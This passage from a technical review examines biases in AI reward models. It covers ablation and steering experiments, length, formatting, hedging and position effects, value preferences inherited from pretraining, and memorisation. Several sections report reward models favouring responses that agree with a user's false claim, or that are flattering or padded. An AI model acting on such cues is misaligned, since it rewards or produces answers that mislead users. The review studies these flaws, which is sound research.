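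A simpler explanation is that the removed neurons carry the preference, without any of them working against the other goal. In both kinds of model, removing neurons moved accuracy on all eight safety tasks towards the level of random guessing. The helpful models had preferred the dangerous response so consistently that they scored 0.2% on one task, and this rose to 14% after the removal. On prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, where the model should prefer a real answer to a refusal, the same models fell from 91% to 70%. Losing part of the preference signal would produce both changes. The reward scores also clustered closer to zero after the removal.

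The models trained on both goals give better evidence of conflict. About half of the neurons on either the helpful or the harmless list were on both. Setting the shared neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while setting the neurons on only one list to zero lowered it by at most 1.2. The comparison is uneven because an overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as each of the others, and the shared neurons probably also have larger activations, since they are on both lists.

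Tanwar and Atanasova then patched the shared neurons with activations from the helpful model and, separately, from the harmless model. They scored agreement as +1 when both patches changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they changed it in opposite directions. On safety tasks the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons, so helpfulness and harmlessness did seem to depend on the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was close to zero. Unlike Nadaf's patches, these patches exchanged activations between two models given the same text, so differences in length could not distort the results.

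### Adding a concept to the final state

Nadaf's other intervention adds a direction to the state instead of swapping an output. For each of six concepts, Nadaf computed a difference-of-means direction, v, from the final-layer states of texts with more of the concept and texts with less of it. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between v and w. The causal slope is how much the score rose per unit of α when Nadaf added αv to the state at the readout position, with α between −2 and 2.

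| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ alignment | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
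| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's score rose in a straight line as α increased. Nadaf sees this as a strong sign that the network represents the concept as a linear direction. But the library adds the vector at the layer it came from, which is the final layer by default, and only the normalisation and the linear head come after that. Apart from the normalisation, the change in the score has to be

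Δr = α · |w| · alignment

where |w| is the length of the reward direction. A random vector would also give a straight line. The slope divided by the alignment should be the same number for every concept, and on Skywork it is, to within about 5%. The slopes therefore add almost nothing to the alignments. Adding the vector in a middle layer would be a real test, because the rest of the network would then have to respond to it.

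On ArmoRM, the same ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10, as expected if the average of the 19 directions poorly approximates the direction ArmoRM uses on a given prompt. The same problem may partly explain ArmoRM's low alignments. They are still larger than chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016.

The alignments also may not reflect how each concept affects the score. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so if one raises the score, the other should lower it. But in both Skywork and ArmoRM, the two have positive alignments of similar size. Their vectors probably share something mostly unrelated to either concept, such as length or more careful writing in the examples that show the concept. In small tests on whole responses, Nadaf also found that Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording and to agreement with a user's false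 claim, although both concepts have positive alignments.

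## How much do length, formatting, confidence and agreement move the score?

Small changes in style can decide which response a reward model picks, even when one response is right and the other is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The direction of a bias can also differ between models. An older model favours long answers, while several newer ones penalise padding. People like some of these cues too, so a model that responds to them is not always making a mistake.

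Most studies count how often a cue changes the model's choice, because reward models score on different scales. But the resulting percentages depend on how close the two scores in each test pair are, as well as on the model. For example, a cue worth 1 point reverses the choice when the better response leads by 0.5 points, but not when it leads by 3.

### Why correlation misleads

Comparing a reward model's average score for long responses with its average for short ones doesn't isolate length bias, because long responses differ from short ones in other ways. If the people who write long answers also check their facts more carefully, a reward model that rewards only accuracy will still give long answers higher average scores.

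A better question is what the same response would have scored if only its length had been different. Averaged over many responses, the answer is the average treatment effect of length:

effect = average of (score of the long version − score of the short version)

A dataset normally contains only one version of each response, so researchers have a language model write the other, but these models change more than they should. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only the tone. If the reward model penalizes typos, the rewritten version gains points unrelated to tone.

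Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Suppose the original response is short. GPT-4o first makes it longer, then makes the longer version short again. RATE compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out. Both have been through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling, and the effect of the spelling cancels. If Re(y, long) stands for rewriting response y to be long, and R for the score, the estimate from a short original is

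δ = R(Re(y, long)) − R(Re(Re(y, long), short))

For a long original, the order is reversed:

δ = R(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(Re(y, short))

The average of δ over all responses is the RATE estimate.

One of Reber and colleagues' examples shows how much the second rewrite can matter. ArmoRM gave the original, a forum answer about shooter games typed without capital letters, a score of 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that text again, the score fell only to 0.147. Length therefore appears to add 0.038 when the original is compared with the longer rewrite, but only 0.008 when the two rewrites are compared. About four fifths of the apparent gain came from tidier writing or other side effects of rewriting. Across the eight length examples printed for this dataset, the average effect is 0.019 by the first comparison and 0.002 by the second. Eight examples are too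 few to estimate the effect, but they show how easily a single rewrite can exaggerate it.

Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score. In both the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite method, starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score, and the effect grew with the number of typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

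On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. The developers of one model they tested had set out to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the newer model improved less on length bias than it first appeared to.

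RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the property under study. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length. A rewriter that lengthens a text may add useful facts, and one that shortens it may drop them. RATE would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length. Its length estimates are therefore best read as the effect of GPT-4o making a text longer or shorter.

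### Length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported that reward models turn a mild preference for longer responses in the training data into a strong correlation between length and score (cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*).

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for length bias: three from the Skywork-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model based on DeBERTa. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they took a correct solution and a wrong one from a Llama model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one as often after the expansion as before it.

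The last column below shows a different measure, the rank correlation between score and length across all the responses in RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct solution | Picks verbose correct solution | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
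| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when it was longer. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was longer. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points, to slightly better than random guessing. Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

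The correlations alone would suggest that all five models favour length. Part of the difference comes from pooling responses to different prompts, because training never puts scores for different prompts on a common scale. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and correlated score with length separately for each prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.10. Those prompts came from another dataset, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but the drop is large.

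A weakness of the GSM8K test is that only the verbose solution went through a rewriter. RATE was meant to replace this single-rewrite design. If the Llama model introduced mistakes while expanding some solutions, those solutions deserved lower scores. The instruction also asked for a solution two to three times as long with the same answer, which encourages padding. The result therefore shows that newer reward models score padded maths solutions lower, but it is weak evidence that they score long answers lower in general.

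### Formatting

In RM-Bench, the correct answer has the showier style on the Easy split, both answers have the same style on Normal, and the wrong answer has the showier style on Hard. The table lists scores for unmodified reward models, ordered by their Hard score. Rows 1, 2 and 4 to 8 come from Sun and colleagues, row 3 from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
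|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| GRM Gemma 2 2B | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (original) | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| QRM Llama 8B | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B, from base model | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 |
| URM Llama 8B | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
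| Skywork-V2 Qwen 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

Six of the eleven models score below 50% on Hard, which is worse than random guessing. All of them do well on Normal, so they can often identify the correct answer, but they give correctness too little weight when the other answer looks better. Changing only the style of the answers, from Easy to Hard, lowers Tulu-3's accuracy by 58 points. The Skywork-V2 models are less affected, though even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version loses 22 points.

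A model can score higher on Hard without giving less weight to style. If it is better at recognising correct answers, it scores them further above the wrong ones, and the same bonus for style then reverses fewer choices. The 8B Qwen model beats the original Skywork model by 11 points on Normal and by 23 on Hard, so better judgement of content probably explains some of its lead on Hard.

The AllenAI model penalised verbose maths solutions more than any other model in the GSM8K test, yet it scores only 43.8% on Hard, where the wrong answers are longer or more heavily formatted. It may reward Markdown more than it penalises length. Or it may penalise padding but reward detail, since RM-Bench's longer answers are more informative and not just wordier. The three published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but separate scores for short answers paired with long plain ones could.

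Nadaf reports that the original Skywork line penalises formatting, which conflicts with these results, but that finding is based on two pairs of responses. The bias tests that come with *reward-lens* use one to three pairs per cue and report Cohen's d, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation. A standard deviation calculated from only two differences can be very small by chance. Score differences of −0.05 and −0.06, for example, would give a d of about −7.8, which is very large even though the score barely changed. Nadaf warns that the values are unstable, and they cannot support a conclusion about any of the cues, including the apparent differences between Skywork and ArmoRM.

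### Hedging and stated confidence

To test the effect of expressing uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared two ways of giving an answer to a multiple-choice question. The direct version was "The answer is" followed by the answer. The hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible responses in this order:

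correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, because readers prefer a correct answer to be clear. The models should still score a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one, and should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but they did neither.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Prefers hedged to direct when both are wrong |
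|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 27–39% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 2–10% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 3–24% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 6–63% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 1–10% |

The ranges cover four datasets. On multiple-choice maths problems, the Skywork-V2 Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The AllenAI model's 63% comes from PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. This is the only case in which a model usually scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version.

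The Skywork-V2 Llama reward model penalised hedging on correct answers almost as often when it couldn't identify the correct answer as when it could. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model picked the right answer when nothing was hedged. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it had got right and 98.6% of the time on those it had got wrong.

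These answers are very short, so the hedge makes up much of each one. One uncertain sentence would probably matter less in an answer of several paragraphs. The tests also used only one hedging phrase, and a reward model may score answers differently when the hedge names a specific doubt.

Another test added a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer. Ideally, a reward model would prefer the high label on questions it answers correctly and the low label on the others. The correlation between the label it preferred and whether it was correct ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Skywork-V2 Llama model. The Skywork result shows that some reward models' preferences for stated confidence are related to their own accuracy, even though this model almost always gives answers with hedging phrases a lower score.

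### Agreement with the user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that models trained on preferences often favour a response that agrees with the user over a correct one. Fein and colleagues tested whether this is still true. They kept only the questions that a reward model already answered correctly, then added a sentence to the user's message suggesting an answer.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
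|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. The subject of the question made a large difference. The AllenAI model sided with a mistaken user 76% of the time on maths problems but 27% of the time on PlausibleQA. It is unclear why a user's opinion would matter most in maths, where a reward model could in principle check the answer.

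Some changes of choice have causes other than agreement with the user. The second column shows that some models switched away from a correct answer even when the user had suggested it. Models also get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. These questions pass the filter, and any change to the prompt could then change the model's choice. This matters most for DeBERTa, whose 26.4% on RewardBench 2 is barely above random guessing. Its two agreement rates are almost the same, so its choices don't seem to depend on whether the user is right. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt instead of a suggested answer would show how many choices change for reasons other than agreement.

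Politeness can have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues added small polite touches to the worse response in each pair, the original Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

### Answer position and familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues also found two biases that researchers had not described in reward models before. One concerns the order of options in a multiple-choice question. They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured accuracy at each. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and dataset. A standard deviation of 27.7 would arise, for example, if accuracy were about 28 points above average at two positions and 28 below at the other two.

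DeBERTa had the highest values and strongly favoured the last option. The newer models preferred the first option to the last, and the size of the effect varied a lot by subject. The three Skywork-V2 models had standard deviations of 2 points or less on MMLU, but 7.6 to 17.2 points on maths.

In this format the response includes the letter of the chosen option, so a model might score some letters higher than others. A second test removed the letters and listed the options in a sentence. The Skywork-V2 Llama model's accuracy on maths still differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last in the list, even though the response was identical. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero.

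The other bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten models, Fein and colleagues measured how likely it found a response compared with the other nine:

familiarity to model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other nine

A high value means that the text reads more like model m's writing. They computed this for 4,800 responses and correlated it with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for every reward model, although some individual ones were between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

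This is the study's weakest evidence of bias, because it has the problem that RATE was designed to avoid. Some of the ten models write better answers than others, so a response that resembles a good model's writing may get a high score because it is good. The responses also answer different prompts, which could create or hide a correlation. Rewriting the same answer in each model's style would be a more direct test.

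### Do people share these preferences?

These tests all assume that the reward model should give the cue little or no weight. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models with people. The team used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five properties: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property, and the majority vote counted as the human judgment. The team gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on the second version of the original Skywork data, and to three large language models acting as judges.

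They report skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the property, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority. A model might choose flattering responses as often as people do but still be miscalibrated because it chooses them on different questions.

How often reward models disagreed with people depended on the property. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five properties. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, so choosing at random would have matched human judgements better. In one example of jargon, a sentence saying that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which few readers would find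 more helpful.

The effect of length fell in between, with models preferring the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, a weaker preference than for lists. The maths results of Fein and colleagues point in the opposite direction. The reward models here were trained on an earlier generation of data and judged everyday questions, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

Flattery gave a less expected result, with reward models choosing the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The reward models' choices still differed from the human majority on about 41% of pairs, but this may mostly reflect the lack of a clear human preference. If people split evenly between the two versions, a model choosing independently of them would disagree on 50% of pairs. The figure also concerns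 compliments and an approving tone, not siding with a user's factual mistake, which Fein and colleagues tested. A reward model could do either without the other.

Averaged over the five properties, the correlation between having more of a property and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The average doesn't show how closely the two matched on lists, but it supports the view that reward models rely on surface cues more than people do. The human verdicts have limits too, since each came from three people reading a single question and answer, and people can also mistake fluent or technical writing for expertise.

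### When is a cue spurious?

A cue is spurious if it moves the score without making the response better. This definition is hard to apply to length and formatting because they often do improve a response. For example, a recipe needs enough detail to follow, and numbered steps make it easier to use.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a spurious feature. Let R be the true quality of a response, x the prompt, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on measurable features such as length, politeness or hedging. Feature φᵢ is spurious if the average of R does not depend on φᵢ once x and all the other features are known.

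Whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose quality depends only on the number of relevant facts in a response, and length depends on the number of facts plus a varying amount of padding. Length is spurious if the list includes the number of facts, because it then adds no information about quality. If the list omits the number of facts, length counts as relevant, because longer responses tend to contain more facts and so are better on average. Lamparth and colleagues accept this consequence and describe their definition as conservative, since it may treat length as relevant when only part of its effect is legitimate. The classification also depends on the responses under study, so a cue can be spurious in one dataset and relevant in another.

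If annotators chose the longer response in most pairs, they may have wanted more detail, or they may have been impressed by length itself. Preference data alone cannot show which, even with more pairs of the same kind. Paired rewrites help because they vary one property at a time, but someone still has to decide whether the change made the response better.

The maths and RM-Bench tests avoid part of this difficulty by making one response wrong. Even someone who likes lists and short answers would rarely want them to outweigh correctness, so these tests give better evidence of a fault than a simple preference for one style does. It is reasonable for formatting to decide between two equally good answers, but a reward model gives it too much weight if formatting lifts a wrong answer above a correct one. The lists in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and the Markdown in RM-Bench can both be read this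 way.

Agreement is the hardest case because a user's opinion can be useful evidence. On questions that the AllenAI model got wrong on its own, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. A reward model that ignored users' opinions would no longer favor their mistakes, but it would also lose these corrections.

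## Do these preferences come from the pretrained model or the preference data?

Both the pretrained model and the preference data contribute. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still differ because they started from different language models. The comparisons also train reward models to rely on cues such as length, list formatting and the style of particular chatbots. Pretraining seems to matter most where the preference data provide little evidence. For most of the cues in the previous section, the data probably matter more.

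### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and include ArmoRM and three Skywork models. The table compares two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data.

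| | Built on Gemma 2 (2B) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, opportunity |
| Among the lowest scores | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness in the Gemma model and training for helpfulness in the Llama model. This is hard to reconcile with the models' shared training data. The order of the worst answers also may not mean much, since preference datasets rarely include stray code fragments as answers to such a question.

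The low scores for words that name minority groups are more worrying. Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. The researchers suspect that identity terms appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. If so, the low scores would come from the preference data, but the researchers did not check the training sets.

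The models' rankings also differed from each other. On the EloEverything items, the average Kendall correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The average between models and people was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

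Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. When the question asked for the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, negative words had the steeper slope on average, but in only five models, which is weak support for the comparison Christian and colleagues make to framing effects in people.

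Two further findings point towards pretraining. The first is that common words tended to score higher, which could come from the language model's tendency to predict them. But common words are also more positive on average. After the team controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in only two models for the "best thing" and five for the "greatest thing", but in eight for the "worst thing".

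Second, reward models built on the same starting language model ranked tokens more similarly. The starting model alone explained about 27% of the variation in similarity between rankings. But in a regression that included leaderboard position, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the starting model only 0.05. The regression can't separate the two effects well, because three of the four Gemma models held positions 2, 3 and 5 and all six Llama models were between 10 and 20.

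### Agency and communion

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". The team scored these words with the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

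When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

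The reversal suggests that the models treat these words as good or bad things, and do not just score some words higher whatever the question. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. Llama-based models did the same with words about authority, so these differences may have little to do with values.

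Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves, using the probability each one gave to 82 nouns as answers. Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency and Gemma 2 2B favoured communion, in both their pretrained and chat versions. At least part of the difference therefore existed before any preference training.

To find the largest differences without a word list, they gave each token the score

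D = ½(p_Llama + p_Gemma) · ln(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token as its answer. The logarithm is the same kind of ratio that DPO uses as an implicit reward. Here it describes the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The weight in front keeps out tokens that neither model would ever write, whose ratios can be enormous. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

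### Does more preference data close the gap?

The ten public reward models differ in many ways, so the team also trained their own from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical settings and data. During training on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The two models converged on the tokens whose scores changed most. The Gemma model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

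A second set of runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after the largest run.

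The gap also remained in two public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But their developer trained them with a penalty that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too. The two models in the table above were trained with this penalty, so the contrast between them may be sharper than usual.

These runs show that the starting model matters, but they are weaker evidence about pretraining specifically, because both starting models had already been through chat training at Google or Meta, which could have added to the difference. The runs with more data also had more training updates, so the effects of the two are mixed together. At two passes over the data and 16 pairs per step, 13,000 pairs give about 1,600 updates and 106,000 give about 13,000. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are probably rare in preference data, so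 inherited preferences should be unusually easy to see in this test.

Work on language models suggests that the training method affects how much of an earlier preference remains. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. If a model already favoured one group, DPO on an even mixture changed that preference little, but a second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove it.

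This probably does not carry over to models with a reward head. DPO measures its score against a reference model, usually the one training starts from, so a DPO model fits evenly split pairs best by not changing. A reward head has no such reference, and training on evenly split pairs pulls its two scores together. An inherited preference should therefore be easier to remove from an ordinary reward model, if the data contain pairs that test it.

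### What a reward model memorises

The case for the data starts with a way to measure how much a score depends on having seen a particular comparison. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) if the pair was in training − the same average if it was not

P is the Bradley-Terry probability from the two scores. Three made-up pairs show how it works.

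| Preferred response | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed answer over a short one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A one-word answer over a long one | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| One side of a political dispute over the other | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model ranks the first pair correctly without having trained on it, because a general rule such as "longer is better" is enough. That rule fails on the second pair, so the model ranks that pair correctly only by learning it as an exception.

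Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other 5. The models were based on Llama-3.2-1B, and a smaller check with the 3B version gave similar results. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs with responses from 21 language models, while Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs with responses from a single model. They then fitted a small network to predict the results from features of the responses and users, and used Shapley values to measure how much each group of features mattered. The table gives the average size of the four largest effects in PRISM.

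| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Length and compliance mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs, which Verhoeven and colleagues call overgeneralisation. On new pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more compliant response, and they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

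The identity of the language model that wrote a response had a similar effect. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as users did, and their accuracy on held-out pairs fell sharply when a user had rejected a response from a generally popular model. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models' scores vary with the style of particular language models. Some reliance on style would be reasonable if the reward model could not judge the content, since popular models presumably write better answers on average.

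Agreement with the user didn't follow this pattern. Features that measured sycophancy had little effect overall. The reward models did worse on held-out pairs where only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question, so they had not learned a general rule favouring such responses.

In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, accuracy on held-out pairs depended more on the user. It was much lower for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave intended to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics and treat the wave as a quirk of the dataset. But these users may have had different preferences, which a reward model would need to learn.

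The team also argue that reward models waste memorisation on easy pairs, because the models gave high probabilities to pairs with a strong user preference in training but not when those pairs were held out. In PRISM, the training loss included preference strength, which may have created some of this link between preference strength and memorisation. But an estimate of preference strength was also the best predictor of memorisation in Community Alignment, where users gave no ratings that the loss could include.

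The study's design limits what it shows about where these cues come from. The models trained for three passes over the data, although held-out accuracy was best after one, so they probably memorised more than they would in normal practice. More importantly, all the reward models started from the same family of language models, and the team did not measure any preference for length or compliance before training, so some of the preference on unseen pairs could have been inherited from the pretrained models.

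### How a small imbalance becomes a consistent choice

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cues in the training data, using 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset. When only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Those responses may also have been better in other ways, but training on this imbalance can still lead a reward model to reward the cue.

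Even without any fault in training, a 54.4% preference for jargon in the data could explain why reward models so often choose it when people don't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses differ only in jargon, the best-fitting score gap satisfies σ(gap) = 0.544, which gives about 0.18 points. That gap is tiny, but a reward model picks whichever response scores higher, so it would choose the jargon in every pair that was otherwise equal. The same calculation for lists gives a gap of about 0.64 points.

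Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote rejected responses to contain a cue and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The average difference between how often models and people chose the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Preference data can therefore change how much a cue affects a reward model's choices, wherever the preference for that cue came from.

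### Inherited features and learned weights

Research on language models supports a similar division between what pretraining provides and what later training adjusts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the answer changes the cues caused. These heads were already present before alignment training. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such cues, was enough to make it follow the cues in chat format. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 tests. The paper studied only models that generate text, so it is unknown whether reward models use the same heads.

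Pretraining and preference data both affect a reward model's score, r = w·h + b. Pretraining shapes the internal state h before any preference training begins. In the Skywork models, the reward head starts with random weights, so the direction w must come from the preference data. It is therefore unclear how a reward model could inherit a preference for "love" or "freedom" from pretraining.

Razin and colleagues' analysis of reward heads suggests that if no training pair compares "love" with "freedom", each word's score depends on how closely its hidden state aligns with those of the chosen responses rather than the rejected ones. The same pairs could then raise "love" more in Gemma and "freedom" more in Llama. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and no one has tested this explanation.

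A model's internal states contain some usable information about quality even before preference training. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) fitted a linear probe to a language model that had not been trained as a reward model. The probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs. ProbeRM's probes, which learned from much more detailed ratings, scored only 1.3 to 2.1 points lower when the network had no preference training.

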